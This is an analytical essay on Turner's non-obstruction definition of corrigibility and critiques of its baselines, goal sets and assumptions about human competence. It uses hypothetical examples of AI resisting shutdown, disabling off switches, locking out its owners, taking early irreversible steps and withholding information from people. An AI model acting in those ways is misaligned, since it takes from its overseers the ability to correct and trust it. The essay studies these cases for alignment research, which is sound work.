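# The objection that Turner's non-obstruction account of corrigibility depends on unspecified counterfactuals

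## What does non-obstruction say, and what does it leave open?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, defined non-obstruction in 2020 to explain why people want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it. His answer is that people want corrigibility because they don't know exactly what they want, now or later, and would like to be able to switch an AI on without losing the ability to get it. An AI is non-obstructive for a given set of goals if switching it on leaves people no less able to achieve any goal in that set.

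The underlying worry is that a capable AI might resist correction. As Carey and Everitt explain in *Human Control* (2023), a system with a long-term objective will usually achieve it better by staying in operation with the objective unchanged. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The bot could steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or it could ignore the request and open a new chat window, and the person is in control only if it does neither.

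Turner separates three terms that other writers on the subject had conflated. Corrigibility, in his sense, means that the AI lets people modify its policy (the rule that settles what it does in each situation) and does not manipulate them. Both conditions are needed, because an AI that allows modification could still talk its owners into the changes it prefers, and an AI that never manipulates anyone might still refuse to shut down. This definition is narrower than the one Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015, which, as Carey and Everitt quote it, also requires the AI to repair a broken shutdown button or at least report the fault. Impact alignment means that the AI's actual effects are good by the human's goal, whatever the AI intends. Intent alignment means that the AI makes an honest effort to find out what people want and to bring it about.

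An AI can be corrigible without having good effects or trying to help. Turner imagines an AI that hurts one randomly chosen person every day, does nothing else, and never resists anyone who wants to modify it or shut it off. So corrigibility cannot be all that people want from an AI, and it makes sense to ask what it is good for.

### The definition, step by step

Turner models the situation as a game between a human and an AI, drawn as a tree. One of the players moves at each fork, and each tip is a possible ending. The human's first move is to switch the AI on or leave it off.

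Turner represents a human goal with a payoff function, which assigns a number to each final outcome. He concedes that real people don't have such functions, but he wants to understand the simple case first. The AI needs only a policy, not a payoff function of its own.

The human policy function, pol, takes a goal and returns what the human would do to pursue it. If the goal is to paint the walls blue, pol returns the human's plan for doing that. Turner calls this the human's best plan, but he also wants pol to capture the person's actual cognitive abilities, so it has to be the best plan this person would come up with, mistakes included.

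With these in hand, the attainable utility of a goal P is the payoff the human can expect for P by following the plan pol(P) from a given point in the game, given how the AI behaves. Call the set of goals under consideration S. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

for all P in S: V_P^pol(P)(on | AI policy) ≥ V_P^pol(P)(off | AI policy)

V is the expected payoff. The subscript P is the goal used to score the result, and the superscript pol(P) is the plan the human follows. The brackets give the starting point, with the AI either on or off, and the off side is the baseline. P appears twice on each side because each goal gets its own hypothetical, in which the human has that goal, pursues it, and judges the outcome by it. The AI's policy is the same in every hypothetical, because the AI has only one and does not know in advance which goal the human has.

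Turner allows the inequality to fail by a small margin, so that trivial counterexamples do not count. The comparison should cover some reasonable period, such as a year, before other powerful systems change the world. Strictly, the condition should also hold throughout the part of the game after the AI is switched on, but he leaves this requirement aside for simplicity. He also excludes silly goals, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, which every AI obstructs.

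Impact alignment uses the same comparison. An AI is impact aligned with a goal if attainable utility for that goal is strictly higher with the AI on than off, and unaligned with it if attainable utility is lower. Non-obstruction also allows attainable utility to stay the same, so Turner calls it a weak form of impact alignment. The inequality does not include the AI's beliefs or motives, so one can apply it to a simple software tool or even to a decision to hire someone.

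### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

Turner's example is a small game in which a human decides whether to switch on an AI. If the human leaves it off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If the human switches it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends. The human cannot get pancakes without the AI.

Turner leaves the payoffs abstract, but the test is easier to follow with numbers. In this example, pancakes are worth 10, donuts 5 and dogs 0 under goal A. Under goal B, pancakes are worth 0, donuts 3 and dogs 10. With the AI off, a competent human picks donuts under goal A and dogs under goal B, and the baseline column below shows the payoffs from those choices. The other columns show the payoffs for each thing the AI might do once it is on.

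| Goal | AI off | AI brings pancakes | AI brings donuts | AI brings dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 (passes) | 5 (passes) | 0 (fails) |
| B | 10 | 0 (fails) | 3 (fails) | 10 (passes) |

Suppose the AI's policy is to bring about pancakes. This policy satisfies non-obstruction for goal A, because the human gets a value of 10 with the AI on and could get at most 5 with it off. It fails for goal B, where the human gets 0 with the AI on and could get 10 with it off. The human's goal determines the outcome when the AI is off but has no effect on it when the AI is on.

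No column passes for both goals. Turner remarks that the game is unfair to the AI, because whatever it picks, it gets in the way of somebody who wanted something else. An AI with a single fixed policy can avoid obstructing many different goals by leaving some of the choosing to the human, whose plan does depend on the goal. Suppose the AI can also hand the choice back to the human with pancakes now on the menu. The human then takes pancakes under goal A, getting 10 against 5, and dogs under goal B, getting 10 against 10. The AI now passes for both goals without having found out which one the human has.

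Non-obstruction counts manipulation against an AI in the same way. Turner imagines asking an AI for help choosing shoes and ending up with blue ones, whatever kind one preferred at the start. The buyer seems to choose, but the outcome no longer depends on the buyer's preferences, so the buyer would be worse off under most of the preferences they might have had. This reasoning doesn't require a separate definition of manipulation, which Turner regards as an advantage because he doubts that anyone has a precise one.

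### The landscape of goals

To show many goals at once, Turner draws a graph called the attainable utility (AU) landscape. Goals lie along the horizontal axis, and the height of the curve is the attainable utility of each. One curve is for the AI being off and another is for it being on. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to the set of goals S if the "on" curve is nowhere below the "off" curve over the goals in S.

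In Turner's drawing the off curve is nearly flat, with a slight rise around human values, because people can do a fair number of different things if they try. When a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a powerful AI with a pointless objective, is switched on, the on curve is very high at the goal of making paperclips and close to zero everywhere else. Turner calls this shape spiky. A spike is a narrow group of goals with much higher attainable utility than the goals around it, and he suspects that most policies which fully maximise some reward produce one. The designer then has to specify the goal very precisely, since a small error loses nearly all the attainable utility.

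The severity of the spike depends on the humans as well as the AI. Turner notes that if humans were far more intelligent than the paperclip maximiser, they could pursue most of their goals as well as before, and the two curves would nearly coincide.

Another graph shows an AI that empowers people whatever their goals, then leaves them to settle their own future. The on curve lies above the off curve at every point. Turner stipulates that nobody can correct this AI, so it is incorrigible by his definition. It is also not intent aligned, because it does not try to find out what anyone wants. Yet if the graph is accurate, people have what they wanted corrigibility for, and it is hard to say what they could complain about.

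Turner argues that even if engineers could align an AI perfectly with any objective they wrote down, people could not write down their own, because they do not know it. The sensible hedge is an AI whose effects are good, or at least not bad, for many of the goals they might turn out to have, which is non-obstruction over a wide S. Corrigibility is a means to non-obstruction because it lets people change what the AI does if they dislike it or change their minds. Non-obstruction over many goals is in turn a means to impact alignment with the goal they actually have.

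Turner acknowledges that an AI can have either corrigibility or non-obstruction without the other. A corrigible AI could still obstruct people if it acted too fast for anyone to correct it. An AI that nobody could correct might obstruct nobody if it hid, paid back the little energy it used, and destroyed itself once people had built a better one. He still recommends building AIs that people can correct, because nobody can reliably draw the curves in advance. He treats this as a point about uncertainty, separate from the question of what corrigibility is for.

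### The objection

The inequality can't be evaluated until we know which goals belong to S and what the world is like with the AI off. Turner specifies neither, so the first half of the objection is that the definition is underdetermined.

The first half of the objection, that the definition leaves some terms unspecified, is mild on its own. Many useful definitions do this, and Turner left S, the set of goals, unspecified on purpose, since he thinks corrigibility is also relative to a set of goals. Some verdicts hardly depend on these choices anyway. He counts calculators as non-obstructive, and only a strange choice of goals would change that. The second half of the objection is that in the cases people care about, specifying the terms differently can reverse the verdict on the same AI following the same policy.

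In the small game, whether the pancake AI is non-obstructive depends on both S and the baseline. If S contains only goal A, the AI is non-obstructive, but adding goal B makes it obstructive. Suppose S still contains both goals, but with the AI off, some other event wipes out the donuts and the dogs and leaves an ending worth 0 on either goal. Turning the AI on then gives 10 instead of 0 for A and 0 either way for B, so the same AI is now non-obstructive for both goals.

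The verdict also depends on a third input, pol. The AI that brings donuts fails for goal B because it yields 3, while a competent human would have got dogs unaided and scored 10. If a human who wanted dogs would have ended up with donuts by mistake, the baseline would be 3 and the same AI would pass. In this game pol affects only the value with the AI off, because the human has no moves left once the AI is on. In most games it affects both values. When an AI hands back control, the outcome depends on how well people use it, so assumptions about human competence raise or lower both values together, though not necessarily by the same amount.

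The published restatement of Turner's idea includes a term for each of these inputs. Carey and Everitt define a policy as non-obstructive with respect to a list of human utility functions and a matching list of changes in human behaviour. For example, someone who comes to like the chatbot (a change of goal) may also stop asking it to shut down (a change of behaviour). For every pair on the lists, the AI's policy has to "weakly outperform" shutdown, which means the human's expected utility under that policy must be at least as high as it would be if the AI shut down. Whoever applies the definition supplies the lists. The baseline is explicit but differs slightly from Turner's. In Carey and Everitt's model, the AI has already made one decision before the human can ask it to stop, whereas in Turner's off branch nobody has switched the AI on.

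No single author states the whole objection. The part about the baseline comes mainly from a reader who commented under Turner's post. The reader pointed out that Turner takes the world without the AI as his base case, and asked what follows if people would have switched on a very similar AI instead. Turner answered that he meant the off case "with a bit of reasonableness". He had also raised two awkward cases in the post itself: a friendly AI whose activation happens to set off a nuclear bomb, and a deadly AI that counts as non-obstructive because humanity was doomed anyway.

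The part about goals and competence comes from Joe Collman's "A Critique of Non-Obstruction" and the exchange beneath it. Collman assumes a fairly broad S rather than objecting that S is blank. The critique argues that the off curve over S is probably spiky already, because people left to themselves may optimise hard for the wrong thing, and that a rule against lowering any point of that curve then has bad consequences. Another commenter observed that the definition relies heavily on pol. Turner disputed the spikiness and maintained that he had offered a way of thinking about corrigibility, not a rule for an AI to follow.

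## Which world counts as the AI being switched off?

The off side of Turner's inequality is a prediction about a world where people leave the AI off, and it depends on what else they do in that world and how long they have. In the table below, the same AI always gives people an attainable utility (AU) of 60 for a single goal, and only the off baseline changes.

| If people leave the AI off | AU off | AU on | Non-obstructive? |
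|---|---|---|---|
| They work alone for a month | 50 | 60 | Yes |
| They work alone for a year | 70 | 60 | No |
| Another AI soon destroys the world | 0 | 60 | Yes |
| They start a near-identical AI | 60 | 60 | Yes, exactly level |

In Turner's terms, the AI is impact aligned with the goal in the month row and the destroyed-world row, unaligned in the year row, and neither in the last. Holding the 60 fixed is a simplification. An AI will usually do more good or more damage in a year than in a month, so changing the time limit would normally change both numbers.

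A worse baseline makes the test easier to pass. The off value appears only on the right of the inequality, so if it is lowered, an AI that passed still passes, and one that failed may now pass. The same holds across a set of goals S if the off curve drops for every goal in S. If the off world is as bad as it could be for every goal in S, no AI can fail.

### A chance explosion and a doomed world

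Turner gives two cases that are awkward for his account. In one, a friendly AI counts as obstructive because switching it on sets off a nuclear bomb through a long chain of tiny causes. In the other, a deadly AI counts as non-obstructive because an unfriendly AI would soon have arrived anyway.

He answers both by saying that obstruction depends on actual impact, not intent. This seems fair for the bomb, since switching the AI on did leave people worse off.

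Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) treat chance effects differently in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They argue that this should not count as high impact, because many minor things could have swung the election, and they propose counting only changes that someone could have predicted. Turner's formula could allow for this because V is an expected payoff. If leaving the AI off was just as likely to set off a bomb, the risk cancels out. But Turner says he means what would actually happen on deployment, and on that reading the bomb counts.

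The appeal to impact helps less with the case of the doomed world. An AI that kills everyone has terrible effects, and it counts as non-obstructive only because the world where it is switched off is equally terrible. If that world instead contained a month of ordinary human effort, the same AI would count as obstructive. The account therefore needs a different baseline, and Turner proposed one when a reader raised another case.

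### The hall of mirrors

The reader considered the case where people respond to a failed start by rebooting and trying again, so they would have switched on a very similar AI instead. That AI has its own off world with another similar AI, and so on, in what the reader called an "infinite hall of mirrors". The on and off curves become almost identical. The series stops only where people give up and do something else.

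The reader then supposed that the AI is also trying to raise attainable utility. Several hundred levels down, the only people who have not given up would be those who really like rebooting AIs. The AI would end up serving their goals, along with any goals that are easy to satisfy in other ways. The reader admitted that this might be complete nonsense.

The simpler point, that the two curves converge, holds without the rest of the argument, and it is a bigger problem for the definition than the comment suggests. Suppose the AI in the table gives people 5 instead of 60. It counts as obstructive if they would otherwise have worked alone and got 50, but not if they would have started a copy of it, which would also have given them 5. Even a paperclip maximiser is non-obstructive if people would otherwise have switched on an identical one.

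Researchers on low-impact AI had already met this problem. An article on *low impact* from Arbital, a site of explanatory articles about AI alignment, describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each calculates that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same things in its place. So each rates its own impact as close to zero, though together they have a very large impact. The article credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation, and adds that an AI might build the backup itself and so make its later actions look harmless. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if their AI failed to start, people would probably try turning it on again.

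Turner replied that the case where the AI is switched off means what the designers would reasonably do if they pursued their goals using their own power. He wrote that he could easily imagine how well he would do without the AI's help, and that in that scenario he was not really tempted to switch on a similar AI.

This stops the regress by stipulating that the off world contains no similar AI. But people who have built an AI want to use it, so they would probably try again. Turner presents non-obstruction as an account of what would actually happen, and after this reply that is true only of the on side, because the off side has become a hypothetical in which people behave in a prescribed way. It is also unclear what people's "own power" includes. Designers rely on computers, other people's research and existing AI tools, and the more of these the baseline allows, the harder the test is to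 pass.

### The time limit

Turner also limits how long people have. He suggests a year in the post but about a month in his reply to the reader, to avoid cases where civilisation ends soon afterwards for some other reason. He offers both only as examples, but the table shows that choosing one over the other can change the verdict.

A time limit excludes the doomed world only if the doom comes after the deadline. For example, a one-month limit excludes an unfriendly AI that would arrive in six months, but a one-year limit does not.

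Turner's reply doesn't address the fact that a shorter time limit can miss slow or delayed harm. An AI that helps with every goal for a year and locks its owners out in the thirteenth month would pass a one-year test. Turner wants to count AIs that gradually reduce human autonomy as obstructive, but there may be little loss to measure after a month.

A time limit also fits badly with Turner's setup. His payoff functions give numbers only to endings, and after a month most games have not ended. One could treat the position at the deadline as the ending, but then a goal that takes two years, such as building a bridge, might score zero with or without the AI, and every AI would pass for that goal. One could instead estimate the eventual payoff from that position. But this estimate includes everything after the deadline, including the arrival of the unfriendly AI, so the comparison is again with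 the doomed world. A third option is to give partial credit for progress and resources. That could work, but somebody would have to decide how much a half-built bridge is worth under each goal, and the definition has no term for that.

### Other AIs in the off world

In the exchange under Collman's critique, Turner raised a harder case for his own account, in which people who decide never to turn on one AI turn on a second one instead, and the second destroys the world whatever their goals are. He accepted that this would change the off curve, but called it a silly baseline for conceptual analysis.

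This makes more sense for someone deciding whether to deploy an AI. Suppose a developer knows that a rival is about to release a lethal system, and that the developer's own AI would prevent this but leave people with an AU of 10. The AI is obstructive compared with the 50 people could get by working alone, but switching it on is clearly better than leaving them with the 0 they will get from the rival. The 50 is the right comparison for judging whether the AI gets in people's way, but the developer should use the 0 when deciding whether to switch it on.

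Turner then gave an example in which the baseline gets worse gradually. People switch on a series of AIs that maximise clicks on links, and each one leaves everyone slightly less able to pursue their own goals. By the last one, things are bad whether or not they switch it on. Then they switch on a weak but aligned AI, which barely helps but still counts as non-obstructive. It might have helped a lot more in the original world, where people had more autonomy. Turner concluded that the comparison should be with a baseline state of affairs, such as the early 21st century, and need not literally be with leaving this AI off.

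This baseline differs from the one in his definition, and it does catch gradual losses. Suppose the margin lets each new AI reduce people's attainable utility by 2%, measured against the world its predecessors left behind. Thirty-five successive AIs could each use the full margin and pass, yet together cut attainable utility by half. Measured against a fixed date, the second would already fail. But a comparison with a fixed date also includes the effects of everything else that has happened since. A harmless AI could fail because an unrelated war has left people poorer, and a harmful one could pass because other people's inventions have made them richer.

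Adam Shimi, another commenter, suggested that Turner and Collman had different worlds in mind. Turner seemed to be imagining a world without any AI, and Collman a world without this AI, which might still contain other AIs. Shimi thought Collman's version was more realistic if there are several powerful AIs.

Collman answered that only the world without this AI is conceptually simple. The meaning of "this system is off" is clear, though the consequences may be hard to calculate. A world in which no powerful optimiser of any kind ever exists is much harder to define, because biological humans, gradually improved and better connected, might become one, and Collman saw no natural place to draw the line. If the aim is for an AI to beat some moderate standard on every goal, Collman said, it would be better to state that standard directly than to derive it from a convoluted counterfactual.

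Collman also pointed out a difficulty that arises once other AIs exist. Suppose an AI, X, is non-obstructive relative to a world without powerful optimisers. X allows someone to build another AI, Y, which pursues a narrow group of goals in S and takes steps that humans cannot reverse. If X must still be non-obstructive from that moment on, it has to either protect what Y has locked in or shut down, even if it could undo the damage, because undoing it would lower attainable utility for the goals Y favours.

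Collman is right that "this system is off" is the easier world to define. But using it as the baseline also produces the 0 when another AI destroys the world and the 60 when people start a copy. Turner's reading avoids those results, but it requires a judgement about what people may use and how long they get.

### Baselines in side-effect penalties

Researchers had faced the same choice when they tried to stop AI systems from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. A common proposal is to reduce the AI's reward according to how far it changes the world from some baseline.

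For Armstrong and Levinstein the baseline is a world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To make this precise, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and not-X is the event that it doesn't. Because not-X has some chance of happening, one can ask how probable any future is given not-X and compare that with its probability given X. The AI then maximises

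U = u − μR

where u is its task, R is the penalty for differences between the two sets of probabilities, and μ is the weight of the penalty. In one version they describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest gap between the two probabilities for any combination of these facts.

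The wire determines where the two worlds diverge, but not what people do afterwards. Armstrong and Levinstein partly address this by sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. People's reactions to seeing it run then add nothing to the difference between the worlds. Turner's off case has no equivalent of the box.

Turner knew this problem well. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, compares three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, which the paper introduces, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The paper notes that each baseline implies a different assumption about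 how the environment is set up to serve the correct objective.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested these baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. They trained an agent by trial and error for 10,000 episodes, tuned the weight of each penalty for the best performance, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

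- **Sushi:** A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish.
- **Vase:** A vase will fall off the end of a belt and break unless the agent removes it, and removing it earns a reward.
- **Box:** A box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it is stuck for good.
- **Off switch:** The agent can disable a switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal.

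They combined the baselines with several ways of measuring change. The table shows the results for relative reachability, which is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states. This measure ignores gains, so it is the closest to non-obstruction, though it measures the agent's abilities rather than a human's.

| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
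| Sushi | Takes the dish away | Good | Good |
| Vase | Good | Puts the vase back | Good |
| Box | Good | Good | Good |
| Off switch | Leaves it alone | Disables it | Not run |

The starting-state baseline fails in the sushi test because the dish was uneaten at the start. Once the human eats it, the world has changed irreversibly, and the agent is penalized for something it did not do. Turner's early-21st-century baseline has the same fault. In the vase test, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing. An agent that rescues the vase and collects the reward is still penalized for the difference from that outcome until it puts the vase back on the belt. As in Turner's doomed world, though on a smaller scale, the baseline includes a disaster. The penalty gives the agent a reason to bring the disaster about, whereas non-obstruction would only permit it.

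The off-switch result also matters for a test that counts only losses. Disabling its switch lets an agent reach more than it otherwise could, so a penalty on losses doesn't discourage this. Agents that were also penalised for gains left the switch alone, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that such penalties can hinder desirable changes too.

Stepwise inaction did well in all of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, but it has trouble with delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. They therefore project both worlds forward, assuming the agent does nothing more, and compare the two futures. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), later showed in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that this is not always enough. In her example, a car accelerates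 towards its destination and will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later, so the penalty gives it no reason to brake, whereas the ordinary inaction baseline does. Under stepwise inaction, the agent has no incentive to undo its own mistakes, for the same reason that it has none to put the vase back on the belt.

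Doing nothing may not be safe. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that a self-driving car on a highway is likely to crash if it does nothing. They also distinguish an AI that was never deployed from one that is present but inactive, since an inactive AI can still affect its surroundings by being there. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that lets an agent undo harmful side effects without undoing what its task was meant to achieve.

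Later work has not settled on a single baseline. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex test environment, warned that "Every baseline has its disadvantage". Because doing nothing in a chaotic setting leads to a range of possible worlds, it compares whole distributions instead of single states. A review, *Low impact agency* (2023), rejects the starting state as a baseline because it encourages interference. It also notes that the inaction baseline pushes an agent to reverse what it has already done, however much harm the reversal causes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction because it penalises each action only once and never penalises the agent for doing nothing.

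## Which goals count, and how well do people pursue them?

The goals in S determine how demanding the test is. If S contains a single goal, non-obstruction is weak impact alignment with that goal. A paperclip maximiser passes if making paperclips is the only goal in S. Turner mentions a dictator AI aligned with the values people start out with. It obstructs most goals but would pass if S contained only those values.

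If S contains every payoff function, no AI is non-obstructive, because every AI obstructs the silly goal that nobody ever activates an AI. Excluding that goal, as Turner does, doesn't help much, because any irreversible action makes some goal unachievable. An AI that burns a lump of coal obstructs the goal of keeping that lump. Turner replies that irreversible actions need not obstruct most meaningful goals, so somebody has to say which goals are meaningful.

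Between these extremes, enlarging S can only make the test stricter, because an AI that passes for a large set also passes for every smaller set inside it.

### Does choosing S mean specifying human values?

Turner also considers leaving torture out of S. He imagines an AI that lets people correct it if and only if it knows they are not trying to maximise torture, and he thinks most people would still call it corrigible. Leaving torture out of S would mean that resisting torturers doesn't count as obstruction, but it wouldn't require the AI to resist them.

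These exclusions depend on value judgements, but choosing S is easier than specifying human values. To align an AI with a single goal, designers have to identify the right one, whereas S only has to contain it. If it does, a non-obstructive AI leaves people no worse off, as judged by their true goal, even if nobody knows which goal that is. Including a wrong goal may rule out a helpful AI, but leaving out the true goal removes the guarantee, which is a reason to make S broad.

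Turner describes an AI that could in theory do as well as possible for the vast majority of goals. At each turn the human names a goal and takes an action, and the AI takes the best action for that goal. The AI needs no list of human values because the human supplies the goal, but the human has to name the right one, and Turner's argument starts from the fact that people don't know which goal that is. He also expects that in practice an AI will help less with each goal if it has to avoid obstructing more goals.

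A commenter on Collman's critique suggested deriving S from pol instead, by looking at how people behave and including every goal that would make them behave that way. These goals would presumably be similar to one another. But any error in the model of human behaviour would then carry over into S.

One mathematical result might seem to rule out a broad S. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some AI, who exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective gives a number between 0 and 1 to each state of some task. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and they finish when any two of them, with high probability, have estimates of each objective's expected value that differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, they must exchange at least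 on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits, however much computing power they have. The bound doubles when the number of objectives doubles. That is manageable for a short list, but not if there is a separate objective for every state of a complicated world. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes this as a reason to settle on a small set of values.

The theorem doesn't limit the size of S, because an AI can be non-obstructive without reaching agreement with anyone. In Turner's example, an AI gives people a lot of money and then shuts off. This helps with a goal P and with its exact opposite, −P, and requires no messages about either. The bound would matter more to designers who wanted to verify non-obstruction by comparing their estimates with the AI's for every goal in S. Even then, it describes the worst case, and the goals in a realistic S have a lot in common.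 Making S small to reduce communication would also remove the protection for people who don't know their own goal.

### A spike inside S

Collman starts from a broad S and asks how well people would do if they left the AI off. Collman thinks nobody would be worried about AI if the off curve were really as flat as Turner draws it. The usual fear is that people will become very good at optimising and then aim at the wrong target or miss the right one. The off curve would then have spikes, because people would do extremely well for only a few goals.

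A spike outside S, such as one at paperclips, doesn't harm the test, though Collman thinks non-obstruction is probably useful in that case only for ruling out hellish outcomes. A spike inside S is a problem because non-obstruction doesn't allow a worse result for any goal in S. The AI has to preserve the spike even if lowering it slightly would improve the results for every other goal.

Collman's example is "The 80s hairstyle enthusiast's utopia". Suppose that without the AI, people would mistakenly release an optimiser too early, and it would turn the world into this utopia whatever they had been trying to achieve. The numbers below are invented to show the structure of the case.

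| Goal | AI off | AI secures the 80s utopia | AI helps people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80s utopia | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Every other goal in S | 20 | 25 | 80 |

The AI in the third column passes and the AI in the last column fails, although almost everyone would prefer the last column. The 80s goal does worse in the last column because reaching its peak requires optimising for it before people have had time to reflect.

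The AI in the third column also can't wait for people to make their mistake. If they later saw that they could have the last column and chose it, the AI would have to let them have it or obstruct them then. Collman infers that the AI would have to take irreversible steps early, while people were still heading for the 80s utopia, so that switching it off would never help with any goal. It would do this because it could predict that people would come to prefer something else.

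Collman later added that one spike covering all of S is unlikely, and that many narrow spikes over small parts of S are more probable. These could arise when people optimise for a set of goals that leaves out something they care about. For example, almost every goal in a group might give some value to a component that one goal ignores. If people optimise hard for that one goal, they sacrifice the component and find out too late that they wanted it.

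### Turner's replies

Turner answered that each point on the off curve is a separate counterfactual, not the value of one default outcome. For Collman's graph to be right, people would have to end up with the 80s utopia whichever goal they pursued. Turner found this a little weird, because it would mean that civilisations tend to solve alignment well enough to avoid the usual catastrophe but not well enough to avoid the 80s utopia.

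He also doubted that the off curve is very spiky, partly because of the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly the idea that a strategy for gaining influence in pursuit of one goal usually has a counterpart that works for others. If so, people should be able to find reasonable ways to pursue many different goals. Shimi, who also commented on the critique, added that people might optimise for the wrong goal in every case, in which case each goal could have its own spike and the result would be flat. Collman thought this would take a miraculous coincidence, because the mistakes would have to be about equally damaging for every goal.

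Turner accepts that non-obstruction protects any spikes inside S, and that people should aim for something better. He regards non-obstruction as a minimum that many AIs could exceed, most simply by empowering people in general.

The point about separate counterfactuals weakens the 80s example, but not the general argument. Collman replied that different goals can lead to the same outcome because pol includes people's mistakes. Even the AI that hands out money can fail this way. If people with the goal −P use software with a bug that makes them pursue P instead, more money leaves them worse off. The AI could warn them to stop and fix the bug, but a delay might slightly hurt people who really want P.

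### Advice that costs one goal a little

Collman's other main example requires only two goals, P and Q, that people cannot yet tell apart, and does not need a strange civilisation. People follow the same plan whichever goal they have, and that plan happens to be excellent for Q and poor for P. The AI knows of a compromise that is nearly as good for Q and much better for P. The 99% figure for Q is Collman's, and the 95 for P below is an illustration.

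| Goal | AI off: current plan | AI on: people follow its advice |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 95 |
| Q | 100 | 99 |

Strict non-obstruction forbids the advice because Q loses one point. If the two payoffs are on comparable scales, people who thought the two goals equally likely would expect 70 from the current plan and 97 from the compromise, and anyone should take the advice unless they were more than about 98% sure that their goal was Q. Collman also concluded that an AI held to strict non-obstruction would often have a reason to hide information from people.

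This case is close to the centre of Turner's account. People want non-obstruction because they don't know their own goals, so a realistic pol has to include that ignorance. If they can't distinguish P from Q, then pol(P) and pol(Q) are the same plan, and information that helps them hedge will often lead to a worse result for the goal that the plan happened to suit. Turner's notation makes this easy to miss because it gives the human a definite goal and a plan made for that goal.

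### How competent is pol?

One way to avoid spikes is to assume that people pursue every goal well. Collman objected that this makes the test unsafe, because the AI may put people "on a knife-edge between chasms" and blame them for falling. Suppose that without the AI, real people would get 50 and perfect planners would get 60. The AI rearranges the world so that a perfect plan yields 70 and any slip leads to disaster, worth 0. If the formula assumes perfect planners, the AI passes by 70 to 60, even though real people would slip and drop from 50 to 0.

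With a realistic pol, this AI fails by 0 to 50, as it should, but pol then includes the mistakes that produce spikes. Turner chose the realistic version and thinks people's abilities are reasonable for the goals that matter. So his disagreement with Collman is largely about how people would behave, which the definition cannot settle.

Collman proposed a different baseline to handle hidden information. For each goal in S, the AI should do at least as well as people would if the AI were off and they had all of its knowledge. This reverses the verdicts in the case of P and Q. Informed people would choose the compromise themselves, so the off values become 95 for P and 99 for Q. An AI that gives the advice now passes because it meets the baseline exactly, and an AI that stays silent fails because P gets only 40.

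He later doubted this proposal. The commenter who suggested getting S from pol had also asked whether people could simply tell the AI that their goals were not on a spike. Collman answered that this would amount to claiming they were competent enough to have no blind spots and never aim at the wrong target. He decided that both ideas assumed an unrealistically capable pol, and so would let the AI set traps that only better-informed people could avoid.

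That is true if the informed people appear on both sides of the inequality. In Collman's first wording, they appear only on the side where the AI is off, and the side where it is on is still what real people would get. The standard then rises with the AI's knowledge. If two AIs behaved identically but only one knew how to cure a disease, that one could fail while the other passed. Turner's inequality took no account of what the AI knows. The revised test would also require much more than staying out of people's way, since an AI could fail by keeping useful knowledge to itself.

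### The 98% margin

After discussing the critique, Collman and Turner agreed that the problem was real and that a small margin, which Turner's definition already allowed, would deal with the likely cases. In Collman's example, people must keep at least 98% of the attainable utility they would have with the AI off, for every goal in S.

The AI may now give the advice about P and Q, because Q keeps 99%. Collman also thought the margin would leave room for a long period of reflection, because a few thousand years of thinking might lose a good deal of attainable utility but, under likely conditions, less than 2% of it. In the 80s table the thoughtful AI still fails because it keeps only 90%, but it would pass if reflection lowered the score for the 80s goal by no more than 2 points.

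A fixed margin does not account for how much the other goals gain. An AI that lowers Q by 2 points and leaves P unchanged passes, while one that lowers Q by 3 points and raises P by 55 fails. Collman wanted a rule for calculating the margin a given S needs, but did not have one. He thought something strange would be going on if some set needed a margin as large as 80%.

A percentage also depends on which outcome counts as zero, a problem neither of them raised. For an ordinary payoff function, that choice is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every outcome's payoff can change the percentage, but it leaves the differences between outcomes the same, so people with that goal would make the same choices as before.

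| Payoffs for the same goal | AI off | AI on | Share kept | At least 98%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 50 | 50% | No |
| With 10,000 added to every ending | 10,100 | 10,050 | 99.5% | Yes |

Temperatures work the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is half of twenty, but in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68. With negative payoffs, even an AI that changes nothing fails. If the off value is −100, then 98% of it is −98, and −100 is below that threshold.

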